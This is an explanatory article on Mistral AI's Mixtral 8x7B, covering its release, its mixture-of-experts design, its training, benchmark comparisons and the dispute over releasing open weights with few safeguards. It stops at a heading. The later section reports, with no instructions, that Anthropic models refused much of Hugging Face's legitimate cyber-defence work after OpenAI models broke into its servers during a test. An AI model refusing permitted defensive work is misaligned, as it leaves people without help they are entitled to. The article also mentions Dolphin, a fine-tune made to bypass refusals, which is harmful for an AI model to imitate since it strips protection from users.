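# Mixtral 8x7B: Mistral AI's open-weight mixture-of-experts model of December 2023

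## What Mistral released and how the model works

Mixtral 8x7B is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes in up to 32,768 of them at once. Anyone may download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run it on their own machines. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means that each layer of the network holds several parallel blocks and each token passes through only some of them. It has 46.7 billion weights, also called parameters, and uses 12.9 billion of them on each token. The gap between those two figures accounts for much of the model's appeal and some of its drawbacks.

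### The release

Mistral was less than a year old at the time. Its law firm's notice, Orrick's *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023), names the founders as Timothée Lacroix, Guillaume Lample and Arthur Mensch; Mukherjee (2023), reporting for Reuters, adds that they came from Meta and Google. In the week of the release the company announced €385 million in new funding at a valuation of €2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). (It has since grown about tenfold on that measure. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* puts the valuation above €21 billion, after a round that Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported in September 2026.)

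On Friday 8 December 2023, the day EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act, Mistral posted a magnet link on the social network X with no other text. A magnet link is a line of text that identifies a file on BitTorrent, a network where users download files from one another. The file contained the model and was 87 GB, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts*. That afternoon, VentureBeat contrasted the post with Google's launch of its Gemini models two days earlier, which had included a polished demonstration video. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described people spending the weekend trying to work out how to test the model before any official code for running it existed.

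Mistral AI explained the model on Monday 11 December in *Mixtral of experts* (2023). Some later accounts give this as the release date, but the model had already been out for three days. With the announcement, Mistral introduced Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, and a hosted service, in beta, that offered Mixtral under the name mistral-small. Mistral claimed that the model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. A technical paper, also titled *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), came out in January.

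Both versions carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the model or things they build from it. Anyone who redistributes it must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, and Mistral cannot withdraw it from people who keep to its terms. Everyone who had a copy could therefore go on using Mixtral after the company retired it from its own service on 30 March 2025, according to the date on Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* documentation page.

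Mistral said very little about how it trained the model. The announcement describes the data as "extracted from the open Web". Jiang and colleagues add that they used a much larger share of multilingual text than for Mistral 7B, the smaller model the company had released in September 2023. Willison (2024), in a second note on the paper, called the lack of detail "unsurprising but disappointing". Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the number of training tokens. Training computation is usually estimated as six times the active parameters times the tokens, so nobody outside the company can make that estimate.

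### One layer, step by step

Mixtral is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers adjust in turn. In each layer, attention adds information from the preceding tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward block per layer and sends every token through it. Mixtral has eight per layer, called experts, and a small component called the router selects which of them process each token.

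The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a small matrix $W_g$ and gets eight scores, one per expert. It keeps the two highest and sets the other six to minus infinity. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights: raise $e$ to the power of each score and divide by the sum of the results, so that the weights add up to one. Since $e$ to the power of minus infinity is zero, six experts get a weight of zero and the computer never has to run them. The other two process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to their weights. As a formula:

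$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{7} \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ makes of the token and $y$ is the output of the block.

Suppose the eight scores for a token are 0.3, −1.2, 2.0, 0.1, 1.0, −0.5, 0.6 and −2.1. Counting from zero, as the formula does, experts 2 and 4 have the two highest scores. The weight of expert 2 is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})$, or 7.39 divided by 10.11, which is 0.73. Expert 4 gets the remaining 0.27, and the output is $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_4(x)$. Expert 6 has the third-highest score and contributes nothing. The weights depend only on the difference between the top two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same weights.

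The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and eight experts. Each layer's eight experts can form 28 different pairs.

Such a router is hard to train because it easily ends up sending nearly every token to a few experts. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) describe an MoE model whose data and code they published in full. When they tried training without a correction, every token in the first layer initially went to one expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, while the other six took up memory and did almost nothing. The usual correction is a penalty during training that grows as the distribution of tokens becomes more uneven. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they used one.

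### Why 8x7B is not 56 billion

By the dimensions in the paper, Mixtral 8x7B has fewer parameters in total than the eight seven-billion-parameter models its name suggests. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176.2 million parameters (3 × 4096 × 14336). Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion. Each layer also has a single set of attention parameters, regardless of the number of experts, which adds 41.9 million per layer. One table of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers converts tokens into vectors at the start, and another of the same size converts vectors into token scores at the end. The 32 routers have about a million parameters in total.

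| Part of the model | All parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45.10 | 11.27 |
| Attention | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Token tables | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers and other small parts | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 46.70 | 12.88 |

Mistral 7B has the same dimensions as Mixtral but only one feed-forward block per layer. It has 7.24 billion parameters, with 5.64 billion in those blocks and 1.60 billion in everything else. Eight complete copies would have 57.9 billion. Mixtral has eight times as many feed-forward blocks but only one copy of the rest, so it has 11.2 billion fewer parameters than eight complete copies (seven times 1.60 billion).

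Mistral released the model's 46.7 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights take up 93.4 GB. Much software counts a gigabyte as $2^{30}$ bytes, which makes the total 87 GB and explains the size of the torrent. Mistral's documentation accordingly lists a requirement of about 94 GB of GPU memory. The same page lists 13 GB for a version compressed to four bits per parameter, but this cannot be right for the whole model, because 46.7 billion parameters at half a byte each take up 23.4 GB.

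So Mixtral needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but does only as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter one. In its announcement, Mistral mentioned only the arithmetic, promising the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. In the paper, however, Jiang and colleagues write that memory use depends on the total parameter count, that routing adds some overhead, and that MoE layers are better suited to batched workloads, in which a machine processes many requests together.

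A computer that writes text for one person produces one token at a time. For each token, it has to read two experts per layer, plus the attention weights and the token tables, from memory. That is about 26 GB of reading for little arithmetic. It also has to keep the other 67 GB available, because the next token may use any other pair of experts. A server can instead produce one token for each of 64 people in the same step. If the routing is even, the probability that a given expert sits idle is $(3/4)^{64}$, about one in a hundred million, so the server has to read practically all 93 GB. But it reads them once for the whole batch, which works out at 1.5 GB per token.

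A company with large GPUs and many customers therefore gets most of the benefit. A hobbyist with a top-end gaming card in 2023 had 24 GB of memory, and even the four-bit version barely fits in that. Lambert suggested that people at home could load experts in and out of memory as needed, but was unsure how fast that would be.

### What the experts turned out to do

Jiang and colleagues did not find that Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, such as biology or law. They ran the model on different parts of The Pile, a large public text collection, and counted which experts the routers selected in the first, middle and last layers. The distribution was nearly the same for scientific papers from the arXiv archive, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems, which they attributed to the artificial nature of the text.

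The routing patterns that did appear looked more like grammar. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did "Question" in English text. The spaces that indent lines of code always went to the same experts, most clearly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In layer 15, the first-choice expert was the same for two consecutive tokens 24 to 28% of the time, depending on the type of text, compared with 12.5% under random assignment. In the first layer the figure was about 14%, hardly above chance. This helps hobbyists who swap experts in and out of memory a little, because the expert already loaded is the right one about twice as often as it would be by chance, though it is still wrong most of the time.

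Muennighoff and colleagues later also found little specialization by subject in Mixtral. Its experts were used close to uniformly across all layers and all kinds of text, while in their own model many experts received far more or far less of a particular kind of text than chance would predict. One expert in that model's first layer received nearly every token from the arXiv papers. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared how Mixtral routes harmful and harmless prompts. The two groups shared most experts, and the differences were modest and scattered over many layers. With only ten prompts in each group, the results are preliminary, but they do not support the idea of a "harmful expert" that someone could simply remove.

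### Did Mixtral start from Mistral 7B?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the experts are so alike because they all began as the same block. Within days of the release, someone had already pointed out on X that Mixtral's weights correlated strongly with those of Mistral 7B. DaehanKim, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked Mistral about it in a thread titled *did Mixtral start from Mistral or from-scratch?*, which shows no answer from the company.

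Lambert did not believe it at the time. The post seemed to imply that Mistral had combined eight copies of the small model and fine-tuned the result, and Lambert knew of nothing in the literature suggesting this could work. Mistral also wrote in the announcement that "we train experts and routers simultaneously", which sounded to Lambert like training from scratch with the same data and infrastructure.

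A year earlier, *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) had done roughly what the post described. The method copies a dense model's feed-forward block into every expert, puts a new, untrained router in front, and continues training. The copies diverge as they process different tokens. With this further training, which used about half as much computation as the original dense model's training, the upcycled models clearly beat the dense model. They also beat MoE models trained from scratch with as much computation as the dense model's entire training. The sentence Lambert quoted fits this method just as well, since the experts and routers train simultaneously in the last step.

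That shows Mistral could have done it, and Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that it did by comparing the weights directly in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Mixtral's experts scored about 0.6 against the corresponding block of Mistral 7B and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 against each other. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, two models known to have been trained from scratch, the experts scored close to zero against each other.

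These numbers are fairly consistent with each other. If eight copies of one block drift in unrelated directions until each has a similarity of 0.6 to the original, their similarity to each other should be about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is inside the range Lo and colleagues measured. If Mixtral and Mistral 7B instead both descended from a much earlier, unpublished model, Mistral 7B would have drifted too, and it should resemble the experts about as weakly as they resemble each other.

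The order of the neurons is a second clue that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one another. The neurons inside a feed-forward block can be reordered without changing what the block computes, so the neurons of two blocks with separate random starts would not be expected to line up. Lo and colleagues searched for the reordering that would best match one expert to another. The best order was largely the existing one for Mixtral, but was unrelated to the existing one for DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1.

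Lo and colleagues call upcycling a conjecture because Mistral had not revealed its method, but it is very likely correct. It is less clear whether upcycling also explains the lack of specialisation. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues used for comparison was trained from scratch, but it also has 64 small experts per layer where Mixtral has eight large ones, and either difference could be responsible.

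### How Mistral made the instruct model

The base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into Mixtral Instruct, Jiang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on examples of instructions with good responses. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of answers in which a person or an automated system had judged one better. They don't identify either dataset. Their stated aim was "careful instruction following", and they left the prevention of harmful output to the developer's prompt or further tuning.

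DPO was seven months old. The established method trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards without letting it stray too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Under the standard assumption about how preferences depend on rewards, one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and the whole procedure reduces to minimising one loss:

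$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\right], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \quad \rho_l = \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after that prompt, and $p_0$ is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure how much more likely each answer has become since DPO began. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and the minus sign and logarithm make the loss small when that number is close to 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

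For one pair and an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1 (Mistral did not publish its value), the loss starts at 0.69, because the model and its reference are identical before the first step, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. If training later makes the preferred answer 55 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one 148 times less likely, the natural logarithms of those ratios are 4 and −5. The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × (4 − (−5)) = 0.9, $\sigma(0.9)$ is 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34.

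Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.29; had the model moved equally far in the wrong direction, it would be 0.71. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model's output could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' logarithms. It would be the same as in the example if the preferred answer became slightly less likely, with a logarithm of −1, as long as the rejected one fell to −10.

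## Whether Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 and what open models took from it

GPT-3.5 was the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, so an open model of the same quality would have let anyone run something like free ChatGPT on their own machines. Mistral's figures mostly support the claim that Mixtral matched GPT-3.5. Independent tests support it for factual knowledge and everyday conversation, but Mixtral was clearly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version OpenAI sold to developers, in programming and multi-step reasoning.

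### Mistral's own comparison

Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 2 70B, then Meta's largest open model. The MT-Bench scores are for instruct models and run from 1 to 10. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | What it measures | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | 69.9 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
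| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 87.1 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving an ambiguous reference by common sense | 83.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | 49.8 | 52.2 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 53.6 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, graded by GPT-4 | 6.86 | 8.32 | 8.30 |

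Mixtral scored higher than GPT-3.5 on five of the seven tests and slightly lower on WinoGrande and MT-Bench. Mistral's claim about "most" benchmarks in the announcement is therefore accurate, but in the paper's abstract "most" became "all". The abstract's claim holds only if the two small losses count as ties, and by that standard some of the wins are ties too. On MMLU, for example, Mixtral leads by 0.6 points, but chance alone would typically put two equally good models about half a point apart if each got about 70% of the 14,042 questions right. The only large gap is Mixtral's 8.5-point lead on MBPP.

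Mixtral's results against Llama 2 70B are more impressive, since it uses less than a fifth as many active parameters. It scored 28.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 13.8% for Llama 2 70B, and led by about six to seven points on MMLU in French, German, Spanish and Italian.

Scores like these depend heavily on the test conditions. Jiang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt to get Mixtral's GSM8K score of 58.4%. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report 74.4%, using eight examples, having the model answer each question eight times and counting the most common answer. Llama 2 70B gained exactly as much from the change, so Mixtral's lead stayed at 4.8 points. On ARC Challenge, however, Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B was 3.2 points with no examples in the prompt and only 0.7 points with 25.

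The comparison also depends on which GPT-3.5 Mistral used. The announcement says it was the base model, and only the MT-Bench row gives a score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation. Other researchers found in December 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo could score far higher on GSM8K than the 57.1% Mistral listed for GPT-3.5.

### The same prompts for every model

*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) mainly compared Google's new Gemini Pro with OpenAI's models, but it also included Mixtral Instruct as an example of a leading open model. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, gave every model the same prompts between 11 and 22 December 2023 and scored all the answers by the same rules.

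| Test | Mixtral Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| MMLU, reasoning before the answer | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks) | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| HumanEval (basic Python functions) | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| ODEX (Python with a wider range of libraries) | 40.6 | 52.6 |
| FLORES (translation from English, 20 languages) | 30.3 | 40.0 |
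| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 1.4 | 8.9 |

Mixtral led only on MMLU with five examples. It trailed on three further sets of maths problems by 0.7 to 5.9 points. Mixtral solved 74 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 122. Mistral had reported Mixtral ahead on MBPP, another coding test. The two tests contain different problems, but the results probably differ mainly because Akter and colleagues tested the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Mistral tested the base model.

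In the two MMLU rows, asking for reasoning before the answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by two points but, oddly, lowered Mixtral's by nine. Some of that loss may come from the scoring program, which recorded a "C" whenever it could not find an answer in the response. Mixtral was poor at keeping to a format. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) told it to output only a number. It did so in 57 to 59% of responses, while Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller dense model, always complied.

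Mixtral did better on some language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as recognising sarcasm and applying grammar rules, where it often beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro. The translation average is a little unfair to Mixtral, because French is the only one of the 20 target languages that Mistral had listed among Mixtral's strengths. Mixtral was four points behind in French and 23 points behind in Latvian. Akter and colleagues also warn that all their results depend on the prompts, and that the GPT models seemed less sensitive to small changes in wording.

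Mixtral cost 40% as much as GPT-3.5 for equal amounts of input and output. Together, which hosted Mixtral for the test, charged $0.60 per million tokens for either, while OpenAI charged $1 for input and $2 for output. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, a solved HumanEval problem would cost about a third less with Mixtral, provided that someone can tell which solutions work. A completed WebArena task would cost about two and a half times as much, because Mixtral failed so often.

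A mixture-of-experts model might be less reliable than a dense one, because a small change in the text can send a token to different experts. Mixtral showed no sign of this when Grover tested it on 240 short arithmetic problems at several settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Its accuracy stayed between 30.1 and 30.4%. (The scores are low partly because the first whole number in a response was taken as the answer, even if the model had started by writing out its working.) Qwen2.5-3B was also stable. The base version of OLMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, fell from 5.8 to 3.8%. Grover attributes this to its lack of instruction tuning, but tested no dense base model that could confirm it. The study is small, and the models differ greatly in size.

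### Had Mixtral practised for the test?

Benchmark questions are public, and a model trained on them or close imitations may score higher than its ability warrants. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this on GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and did not publish the full set. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. A model that does worse on the new set is therefore probably overfitted to the old one.

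Mixtral Instruct dropped from 66.0% on GSM8K to 63.0% on the new problems, and the base model from 59.1% to 55.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 76.0% to 75.0%. Either of Mixtral's drops could be chance on its own, since their z-scores of 1.6 and 1.8 are below the usual threshold of about 2. But almost every Mistral model did worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the family is systematically overfitted, except for the proprietary Mistral Large. With a different prompt that used examples from outside GSM8K, Mixtral's drops shrank to 1.6 points for the instruct model and 1.3 for the base model.

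It is not clear that Mistral trained on the actual questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that models assign higher probability to familiar text. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops. Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model that Mistral released in April 2024, does not fit the pattern. Its base version assigned the text the lowest probability of any model and its instruct version the highest, yet the two were overfitted to a similar degree. A developer can also overfit a model without training it on the questions, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by choosing the version that scores best on it.

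GPT-3.5 Turbo was 10 points ahead of Mixtral Instruct on the public problems and 12 on the new ones, so overfitting hid only a small part of the gap.

### What people preferred

Mixtral's best independent result came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, turned the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The ratings predict how often model A will beat model B:

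$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

On 22 December 2023, Mixtral Instruct had a rating of 1121 and the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1117. Mixtral's expected win rate is $1/(1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400})$, where $R_A$ is its own rating and $R_B$ is GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which gives 50.6%. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a tie counts as half a win for each side.

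Jiang and colleagues say in their abstract that Mixtral Instruct "surpasses" GPT-3.5 Turbo on human benchmarks, but its four-point lead is too small to show that, since random error is roughly six rating points for a model with about 3,000 votes. The Decoder's *You can now test Mixtral 8x7b and Gemini Pro for free* called the two models tied, which is a better description. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had a rating of 1243, which gave Mixtral an expected win rate of 33% against it.

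Mixtral's lead over other open-weight models was small, though Jiang and colleagues also call it the best of them "by a large margin". The next open models, Tulu 2 DPO 70B and Yi 34B Chat, were both rated 1110, so Mixtral could expect to beat them 51.6% of the time. Open models had also nearly caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo before Mixtral arrived. On 7 December, the day before the magnet link, LMSYS rated Tulu 1105 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1112, which gave Tulu an expected win rate of 49%.

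The phrase is easier to defend if it covers only models with equally permissive licences, which excludes Tulu and Yi, which had their own. OpenChat 3.5, which LMSYS listed under Apache 2.0, was 35 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo on 7 December. Two weeks later, Mixtral was four points above GPT-3.5 Turbo. That 39-point difference corresponds to Mixtral beating OpenChat about 56% of the time. Mixtral also did as well as Tulu with far fewer active parameters, so it was cheaper to run at scale.

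Mixtral tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Arena but lost badly in the Carnegie Mellon test because the two measure different things. Arena visitors asked for stories, role-play and advice as well as help with programming, and they voted for the answer they liked better, so a fluent answer with a mistake in it could win. HumanEval runs the code, so an answer with a mistake fails. Mixtral was therefore about as pleasant to talk to as GPT-3.5 Turbo and about as knowledgeable, but less likely to get a difficult task right.

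### Did Mixtral popularise open mixture-of-experts models?

Mixtral's router follows *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Jiang and colleagues describe Mixtral's layer as similar to that of GShard, a later Google architecture. Mixtral has experts in every layer, while GShard has them in every other layer and uses a more elaborate rule for choosing the second expert.

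Meta had already released a mixture-of-experts model with public weights in 2022, the translation model NLLB-MoE. It beat Mixtral in all 20 languages in a translation test by Akter and colleagues. But NLLB-MoE could only translate. Mixtral was a general-purpose model that people could talk to, and it competed with the best open dense models, so it gave far more developers a reason to try the mixture-of-experts design.

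Several other open mixture-of-experts models appeared within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeekMoE in January 2024, and in March Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 and the software company Databricks released DBRX. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B followed in April. Not all of these models could have been based on Mixtral. Grok-1 also uses two of eight experts, but xAI had finished its pretraining in October 2023, two months before Mixtral came out. DeepSeek's paper appeared in the same month as Mistral's, so its design was almost certainly settled before Mixtral was public. DBRX came late enough for Mixtral to have influenced it, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

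The scores of open mixture-of-experts models improved quickly. On Zhang and colleagues' new problems, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 63.0%, DBRX Instruct 72.6% and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct 84.6%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. April 2024 is therefore a safer date than December 2023 for when an open mixture-of-experts model overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo at school maths.

There is direct evidence of Mixtral's influence on software and research. Mistral contributed code to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, so that the program could run Mixtral efficiently. Muennighoff, Lo, Siddiky, Zhang, Grover and their colleagues all used Mixtral as a test subject or a point of comparison, some of them years after its release, which they could do because the weights were public. Mixtral seems to have made open mixture-of-experts models familiar and easier to run, but there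 is much less evidence that it persuaded other companies to build them.

Later designs also moved away from Mixtral's few large experts. DeepSeek used many small ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from for the same amount of computation. If Mistral had split each of Mixtral's eight experts into eight pieces, the router could have picked 16 of the 64 pieces for each token with the same amount of computation as two whole experts. This would have increased the number of possible combinations per layer from 28 to about 490 trillion.

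Mistral itself eventually adopted many small experts, a design closer to DeepSeek's than to Mixtral's, in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes it as the company's first mixture-of-experts model since the "seminal" Mixtral series. Mistral trained the model from scratch. It has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Its documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), calls the architecture "granular", a term for the use of many small experts.

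Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, published with the preview on 6 October 2026, gives 49 billion active parameters. When the company released the weights on 29 October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 52 billion. Mistral had trained the model further by then, but that does not normally change the number of parameters, so the two figures probably count different things. Either way, Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 6% for Large 3 and 28% for Mixtral.

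### Where Mixtral stands now

Mixtral fell behind quickly. Zhang and colleagues note that by June 2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on GSM8K. Mistral AI retired Mixtral in March 2025 and now recommends Mistral Small 4 instead.

Current open models do work that was far beyond Mixtral. Mistral Large 4 finds and repairs security flaws in real software, whereas Mixtral completed about one in 70 WebArena tasks. The price of input tokens has hardly changed: Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* documentation lists $0.70 per million, ten cents more than Together charged for Mixtral in 2023. Output tokens now cost $2.10 per million.

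Even so, Large 4 is well behind the best closed models, as Mixtral was in its day. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports a blind comparison of coding answers in which graders preferred Large 4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22% of prompts. Large 4 is also much harder to run at home, since even its compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs rather than a single gaming card.

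## The dispute over releasing open weights without safeguards

Mistral released Mixtral with hardly any safeguards, meaning training, instructions or filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Its announcement told developers who needed "a strong level of moderation" to use a suitable prompt or further preference tuning, and warned that without such a prompt the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given". On Mistral's own hosted service, developers could switch on a safe_mode setting, which added an instruction asking the model to be safe. Lambert, in Interconnects, thought making this optional was reasonable, since a consumer product needs filters that a business tool may not, but expected users to find new ways around the setting.

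Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on X that Mixtral seemed to have "no safety guardrails", according to VentureBeat (2023). VentureBeat also tried a copy hosted on Hugging Face, but that copy refused to explain how to make napalm. The host may have added the refusal, or the model may have learned it in training. Within days of the release, the developer Eric Hartford published Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained further to answer requests that other chatbots refuse.

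### The precedent of Mistral 7B

Mistral had faced a similar dispute ten weeks earlier, after releasing Mistral 7B in September 2023, also by magnet link. The AI safety researcher Paul Röttger published that model's answers to 178 questions, many of them about violence or discrimination. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* combined these with the outlet's own tests. The model described supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. It refused requests inconsistently. It explained how to attack a woman in the street, but refused to tell a user how to beat his wife and recommended a therapist.

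Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's silence about safety. The company had either run no safety tests or not published the results. Röttger thought a well-funded company owed its users better, especially when it presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. Mistral then added a line to the release page saying that the instruct version "does not have any moderation mechanism".

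Mistral answered about half of this objection with Mixtral. The company itself disclosed that the model lacked moderation, though three days after releasing the torrent. It also published results from two tests: BBQ, which checks whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, and BOLD, which compares the tone of its writing about different groups. Mixtral showed less bias than Llama 2 on BBQ and more positive sentiment on BOLD. But neither test measures whether a model will help someone hurt other people, and Mistral reported no test that does.

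### The case for release

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had explained the policy in October 2023. Mistral 7B would explain how to make a bomb, while Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard would not. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes Mensch as saying, "It was not a mistake." Mensch described a model "almost as a programming language", in which people can write malware as well as ordinary software. Mensch argued that the best way to achieve safety is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what to answer in a particular product. On this view, whoever makes the product is responsible, and the model's developer should give them good tools for adding guardrails.

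Mensch made the comparison more specific in November, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that governments do not regulate the C language, even though people can use it to write malware, but instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks it attacks.

The right limits vary by use, which is a good practical reason to leave them to the product maker. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. With open weights, a hospital, a novelist and a team of content moderators can each choose their own limits, whereas the developer of a closed model makes one decision for all its users.

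Mistral also argued in 2023 that open models would let public institutions and companies audit AI systems for flaws. Outsiders have examined Mixtral closely, including by comparing its weights with those of Mistral 7B, which would have been impossible with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues list this kind of scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, along with more innovation and more competition between companies that build products on models. They also note that weights alone do not show where a model's biases came from or whether its developer trained it on the test questions, and Mistral kept its training data secret. They add that open weights do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply most chips.

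By 2026 Mistral was putting more emphasis on independence. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Fortune that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare asked above all for "business continuity" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). They had reason to worry, because in June a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Customers can't lose access in this way to a model whose weights are already on their own machines.

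Stock also argued that closed models may refuse legitimate cyber defence work because it resembles an attack. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. Its staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open Chinese model. In *开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) wrote that Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face and others signed a joint statement supporting open weights that month. A closed supplier could avoid such refusals by loosening the limits for defenders it has vetted, but those defenders would then depend on its approval during an emergency.

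### The case against

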